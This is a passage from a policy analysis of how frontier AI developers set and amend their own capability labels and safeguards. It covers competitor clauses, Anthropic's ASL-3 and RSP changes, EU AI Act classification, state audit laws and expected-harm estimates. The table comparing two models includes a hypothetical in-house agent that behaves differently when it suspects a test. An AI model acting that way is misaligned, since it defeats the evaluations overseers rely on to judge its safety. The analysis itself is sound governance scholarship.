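- OpenAI's "marginal risk" clause, which is still in force, lets it relax its safeguards but not its labels, and only if it stays more protective than the competitor.
- Anthropic's 2025 policy reasoned that in such a case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", and so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would also have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors", so rivals' conduct still matters in some form.
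- Google DeepMind compares a model's abilities with those of "widely available" models. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, also allows it to justify a release by how little risk it adds relative to competitors. Version 2.0 had no such term.
- Meta's July 2025 framework requires it to stop development only if a model "would uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Once a rival's model can do the same thing, Meta's no longer does so uniquely.

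Meta's wording is the most far-reaching because a competitor's release can prevent the top label from ever applying. OpenAI, by contrast, has to label its model High and then explain publicly why it is relaxing the safeguards. Meta does have a lower level, however, at which a model that gives significant help towards a catastrophe may not be released even if it isn't unique.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each receive 1,000 requests a month for help with a serious cyberattack. Each blocks 95% of them, so 50 get through at each company and 100 in total. Each also has a rule that it may lower its safeguards to match the other's.

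Alder changes its product, and its filter's block rate drops to 90%. Birch notices, reasons that attackers could go to Alder instead, and lowers its own rate to 90%. Now 200 requests get through. A year later Birch switches to a cheaper filter that turns out to block only 80%, and Alder matches it. The total is now 400, four times what it was at the start. The two drops may have been mistakes, or even breaches, but each company was within its rules when it matched the other. Neither company's rules require it to raise its block rate again when the other improves.

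OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective would slow this down. Birch could go no lower than, say, 91% after Alder's first slip, and Alder would have no excuse to follow because Birch would still be stricter. A further slip by either company could still start another round. So could a mistake about the competitor, since companies keep many of their safeguards secret and a rival can easily underestimate them. OpenAI's promise to confirm the facts rigorously is therefore important but hard to keep.

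This kind of drift is predicted from incentives. Stelling and colleagues treat it as a concern other researchers have raised, not as something they have observed.

### Anthropic's change to its ASL-3 security standard

The sceptics' best-known example concerns Anthropic's ASL-3 category and involves no competitor or disputed determination. The category had separate standards for security and release. The security standard was supposed to make the company "highly protected" against most attempts to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the company's filters.

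Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the range of insiders that the ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly, employees whom a capable foreign government had recruited or coerced. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days after it took effect, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 as its first ASL-3 model.

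Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" to a footnote. The model was in the category because it might help amateurs make biological or chemical weapons, and Anthropic reasoned that theft contributes little to that danger. Amateurs are unlikely to steal a model's weights. But someone else might steal them for their commercial value, and copies could then spread to people who would misuse them.

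Whether the change was minor depends mostly on how many people it covers, a number the policy doesn't give. An employee with access to systems that process the weights no longer counted as a basic insider, so the standard no longer required protection against theft by that employee. The change is small if only a few dozen engineers have that access, but large if most of the technical staff do. In that case it might also weaken the defence against criminals, who often get into a company by taking over an employee's account.

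The timing suggests that Anthropic did not yet meet the old standard, since it is otherwise hard to see why it needed to change the footnote that week. But there are innocent explanations. Anthropic may have met the old standard with temporary measures, or in a way that hindered its research more than it was willing to keep accepting. The evidence is only suggestive, and outsiders cannot settle the question.

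Anthropic voluntarily placed Claude Opus 4 in the stricter category before it was sure the model belonged there. It did not need to misapply the label, because it changed what the category required. SB 53 would not have prevented this change even if the law had been in force, because Anthropic published both the new text and its reasons.

### How defenders of self-assigned labels reply

Defenders point out that a company which could never amend its framework could not correct its mistakes. Several amendments in Anthropic's log look like ordinary corrections. One threshold in the February 2026 policy concerned AI that would "compress two years" of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the progress in AI capabilities or merely doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant progress in capabilities. Leaving the threshold ambiguous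 would not have made anyone safer. In March 2025 Anthropic made the policy more complete by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme.

This reply shows that developers need some power to amend, but not that they need to be able to lighten a duty just before it applies to them. The Food and Drug Administration already separates these powers for medical devices whose software changes after approval. A manufacturer can agree with the agency in advance on a plan that sets out which changes it may make, and anything outside the plan may need a new review. Rost suggests something similar for AI frameworks, and notes that the plan's value comes from the agency's involvement.

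Like supporters of SB 53, defenders count on staff, customers and rivals to notice when a company weakens its framework. The evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic lets employees report breaches of its policy anonymously and protects them from retaliation, which is more than most developers promise in their frameworks. But an amendment isn't a breach, so an employee who dislikes one has nothing to report. Outsiders notice changes, but sometimes late. Anthropic revised the ASL-4 promise seven months before Obsolete's article about it appeared. Critics spotted the security change within days, but version 2.2 stayed in force for nine months. Rivals may be the weakest check, since a company with a relative clause can respond to a competitor's lower standard by adopting it.

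The most convincing reply is that developers have accepted costly labels they could have avoided. Anthropic says it chose to launch Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 before it was sure the model needed it, and OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a Critical label that came with expensive monitoring. These decisions are hard to reconcile with the cynical version of the sceptics' view, that frameworks are only public relations. But a more careful sceptic can accept that labels often change what a company does and still deny that they bind it. The risk that a company will disregard a label is greatest when a safeguard would cost more than the company is willing to pay.

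Sceptics and defenders both have to be careful with studies of frameworks, because what a company writes is poor evidence of what it does. Stelling and colleagues say that a company with strong internal practices and a thin document could score below one with weak practices and a detailed document. They also check only whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. They score Meta at 21%, just ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, which also looks at what companies do, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. xAI committed in its framework to share the results of its evaluations, but then released Grok 4 without a report on them.

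An audit could test a developer's conduct directly. The Emirati company G42 promises a yearly audit of its compliance with its framework, although SaferAI helped write that framework and so is not a neutral judge of it. Anthropic committed in its 2025 policy to an outside review roughly once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the right people had signed off on a label, but would not have to check whether the label was correct.

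## The view that an outsider should assign or check the category

Some people conclude that a developer should not make the final decision on its own label, because a review of procedure can leave a wrong label in place. They would keep categories like High and Critical but have an outsider assign or at least check them.

Supporters of this view argue mainly that developers have a conflict of interest. A developer that labels its model High takes on costs and delays, which it avoids if it decides that the model falls just short. Even an honest developer may favor the convenient answer when test results are unclear, as they often are near a threshold. An outsider with no product to launch has less reason to do so. An outsider who classifies every company's models can also apply the same test to all of them, which would make it harder for a company to cite a rival's lower standard as a reason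 to relax its own.

In some proposals, a law or public authority assigns the category; in others, an independent auditor checks the category the developer chose. The two approaches prevent different ways of avoiding a duty. If an authority assigns the category under its own definition, weak testing is the main way left to avoid a duty. An auditor who measures a company against the company's own framework can catch weak testing and perhaps a generous reading of the results, but has to accept the thresholds and amendments as the company wrote them.

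### How the EU classifies the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a category for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs in it if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it.

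A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training operations as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the 10^25 line. With 20 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10^25, just over it. An outsider who knows the parameter and token counts can check the result without judging what the model can do.

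Articles 51 and 52 set out who decides what:

1. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that its model will meet it.
2. The developer can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the category.
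4. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It looks at such things as benchmark results, training data and the number of users.
5. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

Europe puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has to show that a model above the threshold does not belong in the category. In California, the attorney general has to show that a company broke its own rule. Staying silent does not help a developer in Europe, because the Commission can designate a model that nobody reported to it.

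Article 55 requires the developer of a model in this category to test it, including by attacking it, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to maintain adequate cybersecurity. Testing and some notification therefore follow automatically from a category that the developer does not control. The article does not require redundancy, meaning a second layer of protection.

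Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is 600 times the most California can seek for one violation of SB 53. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate the model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

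The drawback is that the category is very broad. Astra and its predecessor Sol almost certainly both belong in it, so it can't be used to distinguish High from Critical. It determines which developers have duties, but not how strong the safeguards on a particular model must be.

### A self-assigned category that an authority can change

Elsewhere in the Act, under the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, the company classifies its own product and an authority can overrule it. This category depends on a system's intended use, not its capability. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and a system intended for one of them normally counts as high-risk.

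Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that its system is exempt because it poses no significant risk. The system must do something limited, such as performing a narrow procedural task, preparing for a human assessment, or improving work a human has already finished. A system that profiles people is never exempt. A provider could plausibly claim the exemption for software that sorts job applications by language, but not for software that also ranks the applicants by their likely performance.

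The provider must document its reasoning before it puts the system on the market, show it to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The entry states the provider's claimed ground for exemption, so authorities can look for doubtful claims without waiting for a complaint.

If a national authority has sufficient reason to doubt the classification, Article 80 requires it to evaluate the system. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply with the high-risk rules by a deadline. The provider faces fines if it fails to comply in time, or if the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

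That last power requires proof of purpose, which may be hard to find, but the authority can correct the category without it. A provider that made an honest mistake therefore escapes the fine for evasion but still has to add the safeguards. SB 53 probably would not require that provider to add them. For anyone who wants labels to bind, correcting the category without proving purpose is probably the most useful idea in the Act.

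Nobody knows yet how well it works. The Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date applies to the uses listed in Annex III, so reclassifying one of those systems before then would have almost no consequences. The Commission had also proposed dropping the registration requirement for exempt systems, which would have made doubtful exemption claims much harder to find, but the final law appears to have kept the requirement. The classification rules for general-purpose models appear unchanged.

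### How developers came to define their own tiers in Europe too

The AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risk but does not specify how. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, provides the details. The Code's safety and security chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, restores much of the discretion that Article 51 removed.

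Signatories must write a framework that defines "systemic risk tiers" of their own choosing for each major risk. The tiers must be "appropriate", measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must lie above the model's present level. The framework must also outline the safeguards the signatory would need at each tier. A signatory may release a model only if it first judges the remaining risk acceptable by criteria that it also wrote.

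Suppose a signatory tests its models on 100 hacking tasks and requires stronger safeguards for models that complete enough of them. It could set the tier at 50 tasks or at 80, and both are measurable. A model that completes 65 would need the stronger safeguards only if the tier were set at 50. The Commission could object that 80 isn't appropriate, but it would have to explain why, because the Code doesn't specify a number.

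Even so, the Code gives a developer less freedom than SB 53 does:

- The framework must be "state-of-the-art", so a single, absurdly high threshold would not do.
- The signatory must leave a safety margin, partly to allow for tests that fail to draw out everything a model can do.
- The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets the unredacted framework and any update within five business days of the signatory confirming it. SB 53 allows 30 days and redactions.
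- Before release, the AI Office also gets a report that justifies the decision to go ahead and describes the conditions under which that justification would fail.
- Outside evaluators normally get free access to the released model and to a version with the fewest safeguards, and the signatory cannot usually hold up their findings for more than 30 business days.

None of the outside evaluators can move a model to a different tier. The AI Office can press the signatory to do so, with the threat of fines under the Act, but the signatory makes the first decision and supplies most of the evidence.

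Article 55 lets developers rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until official European standards exist. Only those standards will create a legal presumption of compliance, and the Code's statement of objectives states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to show the Commission in some other way that it meets the same duties. Adherence is fairly good evidence that a company has a process and keeps the regulator informed. It is much weaker evidence that the company put its tiers in the right place, and it can't show that a particular model is safe.

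### What auditors may decide

American states have mostly preferred auditors to regulators. Illinois went first with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Much of it follows SB 53, but from January 2028 it also requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

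Lawyers describe the scope of that audit differently. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that it covers the developer's obligations under the whole act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), which quotes the statute, says it covers only the section on frontier frameworks, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini agrees. The narrower reading is probably right, and under it the audit still covers the duty that matters most for labels, the developer's duty to comply with its own framework.

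The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains each deviation and recommends improvements. Whether the audit can catch a wrong label depends on how the company wrote its threshold. If the framework defines a High model as one that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks, and the company did not label a model High after it completed 58%, the auditor can report a deviation. If the framework defines a High model as one that the safety committee judges to be High, the auditor can report little more than whether the committee met and looked at the results. The report does not change the label in either case, so the company has to change it or the attorney general has to sue.

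The attorney general may also know less than the auditor. The auditor gets unredacted material, while the developer sends the state a redacted copy of the report. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. The state might obtain it through a lawsuit, but would first need enough evidence to decide to sue.

A representative of TechNet, a trade group, complained that the Illinois law would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations", according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, had said that nothing in an early draft would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, but he became a sponsor after legislators added rules on who qualifies. The complaint about subjectivity has some force, since Cooley (2026), a law firm that advises developers, also expects auditors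 to evaluate judgements about model safety and catastrophic risk. But developers already make the same judgements, and no one checks them.

California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, though neither requires a company to hire one. The local broadcaster KION says the laws are meant to keep AI companies from being the only judges of their own technology.

SB 813 requires a state agency to work out, by January 2028, how to designate "independent verification organizations" with proven skill at assessing AI risk. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly lets developers operate without an audit. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that the developer had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

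CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves an earlier, much stronger version of the bill, under which an outsider would have assigned the category. Private bodies would have certified models and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short of their requirements. Courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person rebutted that presumption. Because the certificate protected developers from liability, they would have had a reason to seek the most lenient certifier. The legislature dropped the certificate and the presumption.

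The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, anyone selling audits of compliance with California's AI laws must first join a state registry. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must tell the client whether it followed its own internal safety protocols within the scope of the audit, how to fix any deficiency, and what the auditor was unable to examine. The last item could be useful if a company withholds its capability tests. However, the report goes to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

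Two arrangements from the same month depend entirely on company promises. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to this. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator inside the company could spot a weak test in time to repeat it, which an annual auditor usually can't. But the evaluator could change a label only if the company agreed to be overruled.

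On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". The companies promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports.

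Under the accord, an outside auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The controls include monitoring what models can do, so an auditor could criticise poor capability tests. However, the accord does not mention correcting a label, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single testing method. Two companies could therefore hire different auditors, use different tests and both honestly report success.

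| Arrangement | Must the developer take part? | What the outsider does | Can the outsider change the category? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | Commission rules on the developer's objections and can designate models | Yes, but there is only one broad category |
| EU AI Act, Article 80 | Yes, from December 2027 | National authority reviews a claimed exemption | Yes |
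| EU Code of Practice | No, but a developer that stays out must show compliance another way | AI Office reviews the framework and reports | Not directly; it can press for changes under the Act |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2028 | Auditor reports on compliance with the framework rules | No |
| California SB 813 | No | State designates qualified auditors | No |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register | Auditor reports on compliance and internal protocols | No |
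| Embedded evaluators | Only by its own pledge | Evaluators work inside the company | Only if the company agrees |
| White House accord | Only by its own pledge | Auditor assesses whether controls work | The accord gives no such power |

### Whether compute is good enough

The EU can assign its category from outside because the category is based on compute, but compute is a rough guide to danger. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, calls compute a proxy for capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, developers can build dangerous models with fewer operations, and a fixed compute threshold misses them. It also catches more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. The chairs of the group that drafted the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, but cited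 estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years.

Defenders of the threshold reply that it only determines where scrutiny starts. The Commission can exempt a harmless model above the threshold, designate a dangerous one below it, and change the threshold. A developer can also predict before training whether its model will exceed it, so the developer can't claim to be surprised.

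That answer works for deciding who has duties, but not for replacing the High and Critical categories. A law could instead define its categories by capability, as California's legislators tried to do in 2024. A draft of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. Legislators later removed the performance test and required a training cost of over $100 million. The performance test would have matched the danger more closely, but someone would have had to run the benchmarks and decide what "as well as" meant. An outsider who classifies models by capability needs good tests, and developers currently have most of them.

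### Whether authorities and auditors are up to it

An authority that wants to rule on individual models needs staff who understand them. In their statement on the final Code, the drafting chairs praised the AI Office's staff but wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also warned that nobody there had the job of following frontier AI development. An understaffed regulator tends to accept what the company tells it and may delegate the checks to the company, as aviation regulators have long done with aircraft makers.

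The chairs thought the shortage could be fixed. They pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying more than government usually does and hiring faster. But the institute has no regulation to enforce, so its example doesn't show that such experts would win a dispute over a label. Legislation can fix a lack of access more easily than a lack of experts. The AI Act already lets the Commission evaluate a model directly and appoint independent experts to help.

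A further difficulty is that an American federal agency could easily lose in court if it invented a Critical category under a vague statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and that under the "major questions" doctrine they want clear authorisation for decisions of great importance. Congress could avoid most of this risk by explicitly giving the agency the power, if it could agree to do so.

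Auditors have a different weakness, because the company under audit chooses and pays them. SB 813 requires designated auditors to be independent of the client and forbids them to accept fees that depend on the result. AB 1405 bars them from auditing their own work, and excludes from an audit anyone who had a substantial role at the client in the matter under audit within the past 12 months. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts. But an auditor can still hope to be hired again next year, and so few companies build frontier models that losing one client could be very costly. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bars the people doing the audit from seeking or accepting a job with the client while they are working on the audit.

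The obvious remedy is for the state to choose the auditor and bill the company. Illinois's emergency-management agency can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the act, but the legislature would have to extend those fees to audits. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan federal discussion draft under which the government would license and oversee the auditors, although developers would still hire them.

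Timing is harder to fix. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing its Critical determination. An annual auditor might not report on such a decision until the model had been in use for most of a year, and by then the developer might have replaced it. To change a label before release, an outsider would need to be present during testing, as an embedded evaluator is, and have the power to stop the release. None of the American arrangements gives an outsider that power.

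## The view that no single label should fix the safeguards

A High label describes only what a model can do, even if an outsider assigns it correctly. Two models with the same abilities can pose very different dangers if, for example, one answers questions for anyone who opens an account and the other works inside a company with permission to change live systems. People who doubt that one label should determine every safeguard want developers to choose each safeguard based on the facts relevant to it.

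How much redundancy a model's safeguards need depends on how bad a single failure would be. The amount of testing should depend on how uncertain the evidence is, since a company learns little by repeating a test whose result nobody doubts. Whom to notify, and when, depends on who is exposed to the model and what has already gone wrong.

Suppose a company labels two models, Heron and Wren, High in cybersecurity:

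| | Heron | Wren |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use | Public chat service with no access to other systems | In-house agent that 40 engineers let change live systems |
| A single failure | One hacker gets help with one step | The network goes down before anyone can step in |
| Redundancy | One good filter may do | A second, independent barrier, such as human approval |
| Evidence | Same result in every test | Behaves differently when it suspects a test |
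| Testing | Routine checks at each release | More tests, some by outsiders, before wider use |
| People exposed | The public | Customers who depend on the network |
| Notification | Published account of the safeguards | Prompt warning to customers if the agent exceeds its permissions |

The value of a second barrier depends on how much a failure costs. If each model attempts 2,000 harmful actions a year and one barrier misses 1 in 1,000, two get through. A second barrier would then save at most $20,000 a year if a failure costs $10,000, as it might with Heron, but up to $100 million if a failure costs $50 million, as it might with Wren. A single rule for all High models would have to require the second barrier for both or for neither.

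Supporters of labels can reply that a framework may attach different duties to the same label. OpenAI's framework already does so in one respect, because a model labelled High for cyber capability needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour only if OpenAI uses it at large scale internally. This condition is sensible, but it shows that the label alone was not enough to determine the safeguards.

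### Limits on risk instead of ability

A developer could set a limit on harm directly, without using a label. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls such a limit a risk threshold. For example, a developer might promise that its model will add no more than a certain number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

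Other industries set limits of this kind. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

A risk threshold is useful because it makes a company decide, before it has a product to defend, how much danger it will accept. It also leaves the company free to use whichever safeguards work. But it depends on risk estimates, which are highly unreliable for AI, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to produce a low estimate.

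As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company define risk thresholds, use them to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a model. They would give risk estimates a larger role only if the estimates improve. Their paper is often a better argument for well-founded labels than for abandoning labels. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is too much, which no company framework can settle by itself.

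### The expected-harm calculation

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to produce the estimates. For each route by which criminals could misuse a model, they calculate:

expected yearly harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They then multiply the result by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public service and 2 for published weights, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its protections.

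One of their calculations concerns ransomware attacks that take over a large organisation's network. They start from 50,000 attempts a year and assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add 10%, or 5,000 attempts. If 60% of those succeed and each success does $4 million of damage, the added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year. Applying their release factors to that figure gives:

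| Release | Factor | Added harm per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published weights | 2 | $24 billion |
| Public service | 1 | $12 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.009 | $108 million |
| In-house use only | About 0 | About 0 |

The model is the same in every row and would have the same label, but the harm is more than 200 times as high with published weights as with vetted customers. If the factors are even roughly right, a company that looks only at the label ignores most of what determines the danger.

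Nobody knows whether these numbers are roughly right. Anterola and colleagues warn that all their inputs are "author-calibrated priors for illustration", and they cite no source for the release factors. The 60% chance of success comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts. When they instead multiply estimates for the separate stages of an attack, the chance falls to 8.4%, which would reduce the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. They report both figures and don't resolve the disagreement.

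Their total across all ten routes is $67.9 billion in added damage a year for a public service. A model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion, nearly all of it through common crimes such as phishing. They compare these totals with a limit of $1 billion a year, loosely based on SB 53, where the $1 billion figure applies to a single incident. On these numbers, a company that adopted the limit could not offer even the much weaker model to the public. Either ordinary chatbots already do enormous damage or some of the inputs are far too high. The calculation also leaves out what defenders gain from the same models.

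The formula is more useful as a list of things to measure. For instance, to justify a release to vetted customers, a company would need to show how often impostors pass the vetting and how often monitors miss misuse, both of which an auditor could check.

### Why there is no number for biology

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons and conclude that they cannot defend any threshold. For cybercrime, researchers can check each part of the formula against breach reports and records of attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that there is almost nothing to count, so any figure for attempts, success or casualties would be an expert's guess that no later data could correct.

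The danger is even harder to guess because an attacker has to get through several stages, and present models help most with those that depend on information. Suppose a group has a 50% chance of getting the information it needs and a 1% chance of managing the practical work, which gives it an overall chance of 0.5%. A model that supplied all the information would raise that only to 1%. If new tools also made the practical work easier, the chance could rise much faster, and Anterola and colleagues think the practical barriers are already eroding.

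Researchers looked for a test that covers the whole process, that other researchers have validated, and on which models do not already score near the maximum, but they found none. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest, but outsiders cannot repeat them. A developer that wanted to replace its biology label with a risk threshold would therefore have no credible estimate to compare with the threshold.

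### Why companies' cyber thresholds disagree

OpenAI defines High by what a model can do, so a model qualifies if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires that a model help enough with serious cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A model can therefore meet the first definition but not the second, as Anterola and colleagues point out.

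Suppose a model can break into company networks without help, but the criminal gangs who might use it already have more stolen access than they can exploit, because they can negotiate and collect only so many ransoms. OpenAI would label the model High. Google DeepMind could reasonably find that it adds little harm. A year later, it could reach the opposite conclusion about the same model because the gangs had hired more negotiators. Google DeepMind's definition is closer to what people care about, but OpenAI's is much easier to test.

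Anthropic has no cyber threshold. Its 2025 policy described dangerous cyber abilities but left both the threshold and the safeguards for later, and the 2026 rewrite dropped the category. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a High label in April 2026, that model had completed the simulated network attack in two of ten attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but no part of Anthropic's policy took effect as a result. No label required Anthropic to protect the model, though it may still have protected it well.

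### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic went further than any other large developer in separating safeguards from labels. Under its old policy, a model that crossed a capability threshold needed the safeguards of a particular AI Safety Level. Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. If it could not build the safeguards in time, it had to pause.

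Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that arrangement for future capabilities. The policy still contains capability thresholds, but each now has two columns beside it. One lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The other lists what it thinks the whole industry should do, which is usually to provide a "strong argument" that a certain kind of harm will not become much more likely. Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry column on its own.

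Risk Reports now serve many of the purposes that the old levels served. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, which protections are in place and how much risk remains. Each report must also explain whether the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models also being dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too.

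A second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals for better safeguards. Anthropic says these are public goals it will grade itself on, not "hard commitments".

The rewrite kept Anthropic's existing protections. In it, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards for models that could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, including filters at least as robust as its first ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, likewise concludes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing protection.

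### What is left of the pledge to pause

Anthropic still commits to delaying its work in two situations. Both depend on competitors and involve what it calls "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
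- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Suppose Anthropic and a careless rival are each three months from a highly capable model. Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and the rival cannot make a strong argument for safety, so neither commitment applies. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even where it has made no commitment, but it has no duty to pause in a close race with a careless competitor, which is probably when outsiders would most want it to have one. A model that could help build terrible weapons but couldn't automate research would not trigger either commitment, whatever competitors did.

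Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. First, models had come close to its thresholds without clearly crossing them, in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", and uncertain results made a weak case for asking other companies to act. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competition and growth. Third, Anthropic might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have written easier standards for its higher levels, but thought that would defeat their purpose.

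These reasons rest on Anthropic's argument that if one careful company stops while careless ones continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its chance to do safety research on the best models.

A critic can accept the argument about races and still find the ambiguity a poor reason to give up the pledge. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, so the old policy worked rather well under uncertainty, at least for Anthropic's own conduct. Anthropic also says the policy led it to build better filters, because it had to meet the ASL-3 standard. It hopes that public goals will have the same effect, but a team that misses a goal can still launch its model.

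Anterola and colleagues worry that competitors will face pressure to match weaker or less verifiable commitments. Anthropic sees the same danger but thinks promising to act alone would not prevent it.

Anthropic's best reason for giving up the pledge is that it can't meet the highest standards alone. A company that knows it can't keep a promise should say so before it has to act on it. But this doesn't explain why Anthropic also had to give up the pledge for dangers it could still handle alone, as it had handled those covered by ASL-3.

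### Later revisions

Anthropic had revised the new policy four times by July 2026. Some of the changes strengthened outside scrutiny. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose the existence of every redaction. The July version also narrowed access to fully unredacted reports inside the company, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. The rest still get a lightly redacted copy.

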